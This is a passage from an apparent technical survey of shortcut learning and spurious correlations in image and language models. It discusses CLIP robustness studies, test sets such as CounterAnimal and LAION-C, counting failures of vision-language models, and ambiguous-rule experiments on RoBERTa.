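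The ratio stayed constant over a fourteenfold increase in data, which is good evidence that it will hold over the next several-fold increase but weaker evidence that it will hold for collections of billions of images. Renditions are also harder to keep out of larger collections. On a separate test set, 95% of the pictures that the photograph classifier accepted were photographs, and even a small share of missed renditions could matter because a model trained on many photographs needs few renditions. In the existing experiments, any missed renditions would have made the effect of removing renditions look smaller than it is.

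The evidence that the result holds for other architectures is weaker. It comes mainly from Fang and colleagues, who concluded that the training distribution accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. But Feuer and colleagues' comparison of VOLO with VGG-16 suggests that architecture can greatly affect how well a model recognises sketches. A model with a better architecture or training procedure might therefore recognise many more drawings after training only on photographs.

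Retraining a model on billions of pictures without a given style would be very expensive, so in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make a released CLIP model forget DomainNet instead. They fine-tuned it on 595,000 ordinary image–caption pairs while also training it to give DomainNet pictures vectors that a classifier could not distinguish from those it gave random noise. The resulting model's accuracy was 45.5% on DomainNet's sketches and 0.3% on its doodles, compared with 57.2% and 8.2% after the same fine-tuning without the training to forget.

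But accuracy on DomainNet's photographs also fell, from 80.7% to 73.3%, while accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch hardly changed (31.5% and 30.7%). The procedure seems to have made the model worse at DomainNet pictures in general without removing its knowledge of sketches, so it is a poor substitute for retraining without the style.

### Sketches of cats and photographs of dogs

A web collection is more likely to lack some objects in a style than to lack the style entirely. At the end of their pruning study, Mayilvahanan and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to recognise sketches of dogs from sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

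*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* reports an experiment designed to answer this. The researchers chose 15 of DomainNet's 345 classes, including lions, bananas and traffic lights, and tested CLIP models on pictures of these classes in one style at a time. All 345 class names were possible answers. The researchers trained every model on photographs of all the classes, from ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet, and varied the other training pictures. For each test style, they kept the training sets similar in size, except for a slightly smaller set that contained only photographs.

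The table gives percent accuracy on the 15 classes, averaged over three training runs. "Other styles" means DomainNet's styles other than the one in the test, with all classes included.

| Added to the photographs | Sketches | Clip art | Paintings | Quickdraw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 19.5 | 20.3 | 34.1 | 0.8 |
| Other styles | 30.1 | 27.4 | 33.8 | 4.8 |
| Test style, without the 15 classes | 19.2 | 17.1 | 31.4 | 2.0 |
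| Other styles, and test style without the 15 classes | 28.1 | 27.6 | 34.6 | 1.7 |
| Other styles, and test style with all classes | 44.3 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 51.5 |

Training on sketches of the other 330 classes did not help with sketches of these 15, but adding clip art, paintings and other styles did, even when the training data contained no DomainNet sketches. General variety therefore has some value beyond relevance, but relevance still matters, because some styles helped more than others. Clip art and paintings accounted for most of the improvement on sketches, while infographics and doodles did little or slightly lowered accuracy. Adding other styles made almost no difference to results on paintings.

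The extra sketches did not help, probably because the models learned a rule such as "if the picture is a sketch, choose one of the classes that appear in sketches". This rule is grue-like in that it fits every training example, since no training sketch shows a lion or a banana, but fails on every sketch in the test.

To check this, the researchers replaced the DomainNet sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the 15 classes rose from 19.2% to 27.1% without the other styles, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with them. It also rose fairly steadily when they mixed both kinds of sketch and gradually reduced how many of the sketched classes were possible answers. Classifiers trained on labels were prone to the same bias.

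Training on sketches of other objects can help a model recognise new objects in sketches, since the score of 27.1% is well above the 19.5% for photographs alone. But the model may still favour the classes it saw in sketches. It could not choose them in this test because their names were not on the list, and the errors might return if those names were added.

Even the model trained on the best of these mixtures scored 7.4 points below the model whose training data included sketches of the 15 classes. When the researchers gradually added pictures of those classes in the test style, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of pictures, except when the test style was quickdraw.

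Generalisation failed more clearly on the quickdraw doodles. A model trained on all the other styles and on doodles of 330 classes recognised 50.7% of doodles from those classes but only 1.7% from the remaining 15. Doodles in general were therefore not too hard for it. It had also learned what the 15 classes looked like in photographs, paintings and sketches, but could not apply this to doodles.

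Half of the training captions for DomainNet pictures named the style, and the researchers first suspected that this had led the model to place doodles in their own region of the vector space. They retrained it with captions that didn't name the style. The vectors for doodles then lay closer to those for other pictures of the same objects, but accuracy on the 15 classes was still only 0.7%.

They next compared the model's intermediate layers and found that doodles shared fewer important neurons with other styles than those styles shared with one another. The similarity score for the networks of important neurons was 0.218 for doodles (quickdraw) and 0.268 for the other styles. This suggests that the model processed doodles somewhat separately, so what it had learned about lions from other styles was of little use. The evidence is only a correlation, and the difference in scores is modest.

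These findings may also help explain the pruning result. After pruning, the web data still contained sketches of many objects and pictures in many other styles, roughly the mixture that worked best here. But the two cases are only loosely similar, because the pruning rule never removed all the sketches of any object. The pruned model may have recognised dogs in sketches partly because it had learned from other sketches of dogs.

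### How many combinations a model needs

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, studied the same problem with simpler pictures, such as coloured digits and computer-generated shapes, in which they could control every combination. They chose two attributes, such as digit and colour, each with n values, giving n² combinations. They trained a network to name both attributes from pictures in which each value appeared in only k combinations, then tested it on the combinations it had not seen. With three digits, three colours and k = 2, for example, training covers six of the nine combinations.

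In this setting, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch was nearly perfect on the combinations it had seen, but on the others its accuracy at naming the digit fell by about 78 points to about 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. If the pictures were simply hard to read, accuracy would probably fall towards chance but not below it. However, a model that had learned that a colour goes with two of the digits would rule out the correct answer whenever that colour appeared with the third. On every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute dropped by only 3% to 17%, which would also make sense if the network used an easy attribute to predict a harder one.

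More pictures of the same combinations did not solve the problem. With k = 1, each colour occurs with only one digit, so the data cannot show which of the two the digit label depends on. Accuracy was still 60% to 80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones after the training set was increased from 7,500 pictures to 30,000 or more.

Training on more combinations did improve accuracy on new ones, and Uselis and colleagues describe three phases. When the training data covered less than about 10% of the combinations, accuracy on new ones was at chance, and even a classifier later fitted to examples of every combination could not reliably identify the attributes from the network's vectors. Between 25% and 75%, the vectors contained the information needed to identify the attributes, and accuracy on new combinations was 60% to 80%. Above 75%, accuracy exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.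 These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test pictures to choose the best point in each training run.

At high coverage, the vectors also had a simple structure. The vector for a picture was close to the sum of one vector for each attribute. In a model with this structure, sketches of cats and photographs of dogs would be enough to work out where sketches of dogs belong:

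v(dog, sketch) = v(dog, photograph) + v(cat, sketch) − v(cat, photograph).

Subtracting the network's representation of the cat photograph from that of the cat sketch leaves the difference between a sketch and a photograph. Adding this difference to the representation of the dog photograph gives that of a dog sketch. In a network without this structure, the difference might depend on the animal, and the sum would then not match the representation of a dog sketch.

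Uselis and colleagues prove that if a model represents each combination as the exact sum of its attribute vectors, and those vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations per value are enough to train a linear classifier that classifies all the others correctly. With 100 objects and 100 styles, that is 200 of the 10,000 combinations. But the theorem applies only to a model that already has this additive structure, and the networks they trained from scratch developed a strongly additive structure only after seeing more than three quarters of the combinations.

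To test whether broad pretraining helps models recognise attributes in new combinations, researchers trained simple classifiers on vectors from released models, including CLIP and two versions of DINO. Each attribute value appeared in two combinations in the training data. The results were well above chance but uneven. On every dataset, the best model identified at least one attribute in new combinations with more than 90% accuracy, but it did much worse on some others. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINOv2 on shape. All the pretrained models did better than a network trained from scratch, and all improved when the classifiers were trained on more combinations.

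Web data are unlikely to cover three quarters of all combinations. The researchers counted which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M's captions and found that most pairs never do. Pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" are rare or missing. The images may still include these combinations, because people often leave obvious or unimportant details out of a caption. But Xue and colleagues' theory implies that a CLIP-style model gains little from details that captions omit.

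The same three researchers later asked whether a model could generalise to new combinations without the additive structure. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider yes/no attributes that a linear classifier reads from a model's vectors. They require a classifier trained on any permitted set of combinations to be right on every combination, and to predict the same probabilities whichever permitted set it was trained on. In one case, the permitted sets are all those made up of a starting combination and the combinations that differ from it in a single attribute. With ten attributes, each set has 11 of the 1,024 combinations.

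Under these conditions, they prove that each vector must be a sum of parts, one for each attribute, and that changing different attributes must move the vector in perpendicular directions. They describe the strict requirement that predictions never depend on the training set as an idealisation. A model that generalises well but imperfectly need not have exactly this structure.

The theorem is consistent with the count of surviving rules, by which 11 observed combinations leave the labels of the other 1,013 open, because it adds an inductive bias, namely the structure of the vectors and the restriction to linear classifiers. Uselis and colleagues found this vector structure only partly present in CLIP, DINO and SigLIP (a CLIP-like model with a different loss). Models with more of it were more accurate on new combinations, but this correlation does not show that the structure caused the higher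 accuracy.

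## Test sets built to expose shortcuts in web-trained models

Researchers running retraining experiments have to decide in advance what to remove. They can instead find conditions that web data already cover poorly and test released models on those.

Most of the shifted test sets discussed so far were built to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet models rather than web-trained ones. A CLIP model that does well on them has avoided some of ImageNet's accidental associations, but it may have learned others from the web. For example, if nearly all web photographs of polar bears show snow, a CLIP model may rely on the snow to recognize the bears, and a test set aimed at ImageNet's weaknesses would reveal this only by chance.

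### CounterAnimal

Wang and colleagues, whose theorem on strong backgrounds came up earlier, built a test set called CounterAnimal to look for such associations in CLIP models. They built it in four steps:

1. They searched iNaturalist, a site where people share observations of wildlife, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each.
2. They removed unsuitable photographs by hand, including those with the wrong animal, damaged pixels, several kinds of object, or an animal that was largely hidden or too small.
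3. They labelled the background of each remaining photograph as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, water, sky or tree, and dropped photographs that were hard to label.
4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs, with all 1,000 ImageNet class names as possible answers. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Photographs with the background on which the model did best became the "easy" group for that animal, and those with the background on which it did worst became the "hard" group.

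The test set covers 45 animal classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, calls the easy group "common" and the hard group "counter".

The CLIP model used for the selection recognised 97.62% of polar bears (ImageNet's "ice bear") on snow but 70.91% on grass. It recognised 87.76% of vultures against the sky but 41.84% in trees, and 56.92% of dung beetles on earth but 17.02% on someone's hand.

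### Size, quantity and filtering

Wang and colleagues then tested other CLIP models and a range of ImageNet models. The table gives some of their results in percent. "ViT" stands for vision transformer, a kind of network that divides a picture into square patches. The letters after it show the network's size, from B (the smallest here) through L to bigG, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

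The last column, calculated from the two accuracies, is the odds of a correct answer on an easy photograph divided by the odds on a hard one. A model that did equally well on both groups would have a ratio of 1.

| Network | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ViT-B/32 (used for selection) | LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 | 3.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11 | 52.17 | 20.94 | 2.5 |
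| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18 | 53.18 | 20.00 | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23 | 66.27 | 15.96 | 2.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57 | 76.96 | 10.61 | 2.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29 | 79.90 | 9.39 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44 | 66.07 | 15.37 | 2.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 | 1.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 | 1.9 |

More data of the same kind barely helped. LAION-2B is about five times the size of LAION-400M, but training ViT-B/16 on it instead reduced the drop by less than a point. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset isn't necessarily less biased. If 95% of the polar bears in both datasets are on snow, the larger one has more bears on grass but the same association between bears and snow. This agrees with the earlier finding that training on more data from the same source doesn't change a model's effective robustness.

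Larger networks had smaller drops. Among models trained on LAION-2B, the drop was 20.00 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.61 for ViT-bigG/14. Stricter data filtering also helped. ViT-L/14 had a drop of 15.96 points when trained on LAION-2B and 9.39 when trained on DataComp-1B, which is more strictly filtered.

Both improvements look smaller when measured by odds ratios, because the better models were also more accurate on easy photographs. Taori and colleagues pointed out that, on other test sets, the drop tends to shrink as models improve in general. ViT-L/14 trained on another filtered collection, DFN-2B, had a drop of only 10.22 points, but its odds ratio was still 2.4, the same as with LAION-2B. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness. The figures support a modest gain from the largest network and from DataComp-1B, but most of the reduction in the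 drop came with higher accuracy overall, which is still what matters to someone who needs to identify polar bears on grass.

The ImageNet models did surprisingly well. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 CLIP model, which is not in the table, scored 85.38% on the easy photographs and 70.28% on the hard ones. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet scored about the same on the easy photographs but almost five points higher on the hard ones. Other pairs were closer. For example, the ResNet-50 scored nearly the same as the ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B on both the easy and the hard photographs. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the spurious features in CounterAnimal.

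### One CLIP model chose the photographs

The comparison between CLIP and ImageNet models is biased because a CLIP model's failures determined which photographs went into the hard group. Using an ImageNet model's failures instead would probably have selected some animals and backgrounds on which that model did badly and CLIP did well.

Part of the selecting model's own drop is also probably due to chance. The easy and hard groups average about 159 and 132 photographs per animal. If true accuracy were 70% on both backgrounds, measured accuracy on groups of this size would still differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Choosing the best and worst of several backgrounds makes such a difference more likely. Chance can't account for most of an average drop of 30 points, but the same network had smaller drops when trained on other data: 24.20 points with LAION-2B, 23.51 with OpenAI's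 private collection and 22.22 with DataComp-1B.

Wang and colleagues reply that they had to select the photographs with a CLIP model to find the spurious features CLIP models learn. They argue that the features are general because CLIP models with other networks and other training data also do worse on the hard group. To reduce the bias, they exclude ViT-B/32 networks and models trained on LAION-400M from their analysis of model size and data quantity.

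This is a good defence of CounterAnimal as a test for CLIP models, but it does not make the comparison with ImageNet models fair. A fair comparison would require a second test set, built in the same way from an ImageNet model's failures. The ImageNet models also had the advantage of training on labelled photographs of the same classes, whereas the CLIP models were tested zero-shot.

Still, CLIP does not have the large lead here that it has on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Broad pretraining evidently does not give a model the same advantage under every kind of shift.

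### How much of the drop comes from backgrounds

Some photographs are hard for almost any model, so a drop in accuracy across many CLIP models may not come from backgrounds. A vulture against the sky is probably flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree may be hunched behind branches. If so, changing the background also changes the animal's pose and how much of it is visible.

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested this by removing the backgrounds. They used a segmentation model, which divides a picture into separate objects, to outline each object. They then replaced everything outside the outline with grey, cropped the picture to the object and enlarged the crop to the picture's original size. A ViT-L/14 CLIP model classified the result.

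The difference between easy and hard photographs fell from 15.0 points to 8.5. It should have disappeared if backgrounds explained all of it, so Rubinstein and colleagues suggest that the hard photographs are harder by about 8 to 10 points for reasons other than their backgrounds.

For this result, they chose the outlined object to which CLIP gave the highest probability of the correct label. No one could do this in practice, since it requires knowing the answer. But a second method that did not use the label left almost the same gap, 8.8 points.

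The procedure does seem able to remove the effect of backgrounds when they have one. It raised worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 95.2%, even without using the label, on UrbanCars, a test set that pairs cars with misleading surroundings. It also raised accuracy from 17.6% to 60.4% on the part of the ImageNet-D test set that varies backgrounds. So CLIP models can be very sensitive to backgrounds, although backgrounds are only part of the problem in CounterAnimal.

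The 6.5 points that disappeared can't be attributed entirely to the background, because cropping and enlarging the object also makes the animals more similar in size and position, which might help more with the hard photographs.

In a second test, Rubinstein and colleagues used AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra input but still receives the whole picture. The gap fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2. This is weaker evidence against backgrounds as the cause of the gap, because AlphaCLIP could still use them.

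Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked instead at which parts of a picture CLIP used. CLIP's image encoder computes a vector for each patch. They grouped patches with similar vectors, blocked the network's access to one group at a time, and measured how much this reduced the similarity between the picture and the predicted label:

Δₖ = s − sₖ,

where s is the original similarity and sₖ is the similarity with group k blocked. A group that causes a large reduction was important to the prediction. They then compared the important regions with outlines of the animal and the background, and counted an error as background-driven if the important regions lay mainly in the background.

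The CLIP model tested, a ViT-B/16, misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Background-driven errors made up 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% in the hard group, or about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. They therefore explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. In about 60% of the errors, the model confused two classes that GPT-4o judged to look alike, such as jaguar and cheetah.

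Agarwal and colleagues also found correct answers that relied on the background. CLIP recognised one water ouzel, a bird that lives beside streams, mainly from the water around it. High accuracy on the easy photographs therefore does not prove that a model recognises the animals.

These figures probably understate the role of backgrounds. Suppose a model is shown a polar bear on grass and, from the animal alone, finds "polar bear" and "brown bear" almost equally likely. The grass might tip the decision towards "brown bear". The animal would still be the most important region for that answer, so the method would count the error as a confusion between similar animals, even though the model would have labelled the same bear correctly on snow. Detecting this would require measuring how the background changes the difference in score between the two labels. It would also help to know whether the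 wrong answers tend to be animals that usually live in the setting shown.

Together, the two analyses suggest that backgrounds cause some of the drop on CounterAnimal, but probably less than half. CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP models do worse in some natural settings, but much weaker evidence of how often they rely on the background.

### Changing the background and little else

A better test would show the same animal in different settings. Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to build one, called COVAR. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and placed the object from each one in 20 backgrounds, producing 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 more versions of each picture, for example by shrinking the object, changing the viewpoint or turning the picture upside down.

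Changing the background lowered the accuracy of the ViT-B/16 CLIP model by 23.78 points on average. The loss ranged from almost none for three classes to more than 50 points for three others. Such variation would be expected if the association between object and background is stronger for some classes than for others. But editing a photograph may also distort the object or leave visible traces, so the new background may not account for the whole drop.

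The background caused 15.6% of the errors on these pictures, more than twice the share in CounterAnimal. When the object was also smaller, the share rose to about a third for most of the models, perhaps because there was less of the object to recognise.

In tests of 18 CLIP and similar models, larger networks were generally more accurate, but size did not reduce background-driven errors by much. Among models trained on LAION-2B, these errors affected about 6.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds for ViT-L/14, 6.5% for the larger ViT-H/14 and 6.8% for the even larger ViT-bigG/14. This suggests that part of the benefit of size on CounterAnimal came from better recognition of animals in general.

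Agarwal and colleagues say that models trained on curated data such as DataComp-1B rely less on backgrounds, but their results only partly support this. For ViT-L/14, backgrounds drove 15.7% of errors with DataComp-1B, only slightly less than the 16.9% with LAION-2B. For ViT-B/32, the share was higher with DataComp-1B (23.6%) than with OpenAI's data (14.0%), though the DataComp model also received slightly higher-resolution images.

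### Text labels compared with trained classifiers

Other evidence is more favourable to CLIP. *From What to How* compared two ways of labelling pictures from the same image vectors: zero-shot classification with class names, and a linear classifier trained on ImageNet pictures. This comparison is the basis for the earlier finding that CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers.

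To find misleading pictures for the comparison, the researchers first divided each image vector x into simpler parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to write x as a combination of a few vectors from a large set:

x = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ + b + ε,

where b is a constant vector and ε is the part the combination misses. There were 30,000 vectors vᵢ, of which at most 64 had a non-zero weight aᵢ for any picture. Many of them corresponded to something recognisable, such as clip art or a car maker's logo. The importance of component j to a label was then estimated as

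Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ,

where y is the similarity between the picture and the label. This is roughly how much y would fall if component j were absent.

For each class, the researchers looked at pictures of other things that CLIP scored highly for that class. They flagged any component whose importance in these pictures was more than three standard deviations above its average for pictures that did belong to the class, then inspected the flagged cases by hand. They found 76 cases involving words with several meanings (such as "crane" for a bird or a machine), 78 involving compound names (such as "Egyptian cat"), 21 involving text in the picture and 57 involving spurious correlations.

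They used these pictures, along with examples of 50 spurious features already known from ImageNet, to test how often a genuine member of a class scored higher than a misleading picture. Labelling by text did better than the linear classifiers only on spurious correlations, and did worse with ambiguous words and text in pictures. Both methods used the same image vectors, so the vectors must have contained the spurious features, and the linear classifiers relied on them more.

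The test probably favours CLIP because the 50 known features come from ImageNet, whose regularities the linear classifiers had learned but the classifiers built from text labels had not. It probably also disadvantages CLIP, because the researchers found the new cases through a CLIP model's mistakes. This makes the result hard to compare directly with CounterAnimal, but both results are compatible with the idea that a classifier is most vulnerable to the regularities of its own training data.

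Larger CLIP models did better on these tests as well. The largest had also trained on a different, more recent dataset, so the improvement cannot be attributed to size alone.

In a medical example, researchers trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from the vectors of a CLIP model specialised in skin lesions. Two of the components that most influenced the classifier responded to red or pink backgrounds, which it treated as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers added red to the test pictures, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. After they retrained the classifier with the red component randomly varied in the training vectors, adding red lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

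### Distortions that should be new to web-trained models

Photographs of polar bears on grass are rare on the web, but they exist. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tried to create conditions that web data would not include at all. The older test set ImageNet-C applies distortions such as blur and noise to ImageNet photographs. Those distortions were absent from the training data of ImageNet models, but Li and colleagues easily found pictures with similar ones in LAION.

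They therefore designed six more artificial distortions, each at five strengths:

- Mosaic builds the picture out of many small pictures of similar colours.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and separates its colours.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping figures such as stars and circles.
- Stickers covers parts of it with patches from other images.
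- Luminance checkerboard makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.

It is difficult to prove that billions of web pictures include nothing like LAION-C's distortions, but Li and colleagues offer indirect evidence. Models did much worse on these distortions than on ImageNet-C's. A standard measure of the distance between two sets of pictures was also higher between LAION and LAION-C (about 70) than between LAION and ImageNet-C (about 40). Neither result rules out a few web pictures with similar distortions.

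The comparison between models and people used 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat and chair, which grouped together 285 ImageNet classes. Nineteen students with normal vision classified pictures in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and 2 seconds to choose one of 16 icons. They could earn a bonus for accuracy and completed 11,400 trials in total.

Li and colleagues then compared the best person with the best of 58 vision models for each distortion. The two did about equally well on the mosaic, glitched and vertical-line pictures, although the best person beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. People also outperformed most models on the mosaic and glitched pictures. The best model was far better on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the best of 58 models is a more selective choice than the best of 19 people,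 and people might have done better with more time.

These results are evidence that some web-trained models can handle conditions unlike any in their training data, which would support the claim that broad training teaches a model something more general than how to handle each condition it has met. But the benefit depends strongly on the distortion. The table shows this for one large CLIP model trained on LAION-2B and then on ImageNet. It gives the model's accuracy, in percent, before and after Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on distorted pictures.

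| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |

Before fine-tuning, the model was above chance (6.25%) on every distortion, but most distortions greatly reduced its accuracy from the 99.8% it scored on undistorted pictures. Its accuracy after fine-tuning shows that most of the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be classified, so the earlier errors were avoidable. As with renditions, including a condition in the training data made a large difference.

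LAION-C reveals little about spurious features, though, because it does not break the association between objects and backgrounds. A boat covered with stickers is probably still on water, so a model that relied on the water would lose no accuracy, and might even do better than one that relied on the boat itself. Li and colleagues think models probably do use background pixels in some of these tests, along with many other cues.

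They also measured whether people and models made mistakes on the same pictures. If o is the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance from their accuracies, their error consistency is

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

Two observers who are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they agreed on 80%, κ would be 0.375. The κ between people and models ranged from 0 to about 0.4, similar to the values for older models. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate but no more humanlike in how they recognise objects. A model that scores well in unfamiliar conditions may therefore not use the features a person would.

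### Chat models that read images

Many chat models now accept pictures as well as text. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors that a language model can use to answer a question. The model can then draw on both the picture and what it has learned about the world, and this learned knowledge can act as a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues tested two early models of this kind, MiniGPT4 and LLaVA 1.5, on CounterAnimal. The models' accuracy was 8.26 and 9.97 points lower on the hard photographs than on the easy ones. Accuracy was low even on the easy photographs, at 47.99% and 40.06%, so the smaller drops are not evidence of greater robustness.

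Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) designed a more direct test in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They altered pictures of familiar things and asked models to count. A typical question, "How many legs does this animal have?", accompanied a picture of a puma with five legs. The five main models, all from 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but averaged only 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for each kind of picture.

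| Picture | Alteration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.12 |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.26 |
| Car and shoe logos | Changed number of stripes, circles or other parts | 6.13 |
| National flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.25 |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.44 |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.25 |
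| Optical illusions | Half unaltered, half with the opposite answer | 50.87 |

The figure for illusions raises the average because those questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on the altered illusions alone was 23.74%.

Overall, 75.70% of the models' answers were errors that would have been correct for the familiar version, such as four legs for the puma. CounterAnimal's accuracy figures cannot reveal this kind of error. The training data fit two rules, "count the legs" and "recognise the animal and recall how many legs it has". The second rule is grue-like because both rules give the same answer for almost every photograph on the web.

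Another explanation is that the models could not detect the extra leg and relied on patterns from their training data instead, which would be reasonable. Vo and colleagues tested this for legs by training a linear classifier on vectors from the image encoders of such models. It reached 95.26% accuracy, so the vectors contained information about the extra leg. The problem, at least for legs, seems to arise later, when the language model produces an answer.

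Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar but wrong answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the background prompts the models to give the familiar answer. Isolating the object may also make it easier to inspect, which could explain part of the improvement. Adding a name such as "Adidas" to the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points.

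Asking the models to check their answers or rely only on the picture helped only marginally, and showing them examples of altered pictures did not help. On some of the questions, longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40%, but beyond that point accuracy was lower when reasoning was longer. Letting o4-mini use tools to crop and enlarge a picture raised its accuracy by only 1.9 points, because it used them for less than a third of the questions. Models trained specifically to count did better, averaging 36.02%.

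In two families of open models, Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, the larger versions tended to do worse and gave the familiar wrong answer about 1.26 times as often as the smaller ones. CLIP models showed the opposite trend on CounterAnimal. The larger versions may do worse because their larger language models have learned more firmly what things normally look like, which helps on most questions but hurts on these.

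People given limited time also made mistakes on the task, with accuracy ranging from about 45% to 96%. Vo and colleagues found similar failures in GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out later in 2025. All these model scores are for models from 2025, and current models may score differently.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) covers a wider range of questions about realistic pictures. It identifies 124 spurious patterns and finds that even the best of 15 models often relied on them. Fine-tuning on artificial examples made models more robust to patterns absent from those examples, which suggests that a model can learn to attend more to the whole scene rather than just unlearn one shortcut at a time. But overall performance fell, which the paper takes as a sign that models may depend on shortcuts for some of their ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of artificial pictures could also reduce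 performance for other reasons.

### Shortcuts in the form of a question

Text can contain spurious features too. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) is about correlations in language models between a text's grammatical structure and its subject area.

Suppose every geography question in a training set has the form "Where is X located?" and no other question does. A model could learn to answer from the meaning of the words, or it could learn to answer any question of this form with the name of a country. To find out which rule the model learned, a tester would have to ask about geography in an unfamiliar form, or use the familiar form for another subject, as in "Where is the liver located?"

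## Language models trained on examples that fit two rules

The geography example has the same structure as Goodman's problem. Researchers can build such cases from text by controlling which features occur together in each sentence.

Suppose a model must label sentences 1 or 0. Under the grammatical rule, the label is 1 if the sentence's main verb is in the "-ing" form. Under the surface rule, the label is 1 if the sentence contains the word "the".

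| Use | Sentence | Grammatical rule | Surface rule |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Training | Dogs that saw the cat are barking. | 1 | 1 |
| Training | Dogs that are chasing a cat barked. | 0 | 0 |
| Test | Dogs that saw a cat are barking. | 1 | 0 |
| Test | Dogs that are chasing the cat barked. | 0 | 1 |

Training sentences like the first two fit both rules, so adding more of them would not show which rule a model had learned. The test sentences do show this. They also distinguish a model that learned the wrong rule from one that found the sentences difficult, which CounterAnimal could not do. A confused model would still follow the grammatical rule about half the time, whereas a model that had learned the wrong rule would follow it less often.

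### RoBERTa and the amount of text

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, ran this experiment on RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They chose four grammatical features:

- whether the main verb is in the "-ing" form;
- whether the sentence has an irregular past verb, such as "slept";
- whether it has an adjective;
- whether it has the structure of "Sue is eager to sleep" or that of "Sue is likely to sleep", which looks the same but has a different grammar.

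They also chose five surface features: whether the sentence starts with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", is long, or is in title case. Pairing each grammatical feature with each surface feature gave 20 ambiguous tasks. In nine control tasks, one for each feature, the labels fit only that feature.

The four sentences about dogs also fit a third rule, "label 1 if the last word ends in -ing", and a model that learned it would appear in the test to have learned the grammatical rule. To guard against this, Warstadt and colleagues generated the training and test sentences from different templates. Where a task depended on particular words, such as irregular verbs, they used different words in the test than in training.

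Their linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and the grammatical rule on the test sentences:

(TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and TN are the numbers of sentences the model correctly labels 1 and 0 according to the grammatical rule, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly labels 1 and 0. With 100 test sentences of each kind, a model that follows the grammatical rule on 80 of each kind scores (80 · 80 − 20 · 20) / (100 · 100) = 0.6. A model that follows it on only 20 of each kind scores −0.6. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, −1 means it always follows the surface rule, and 0 means it favours neither.

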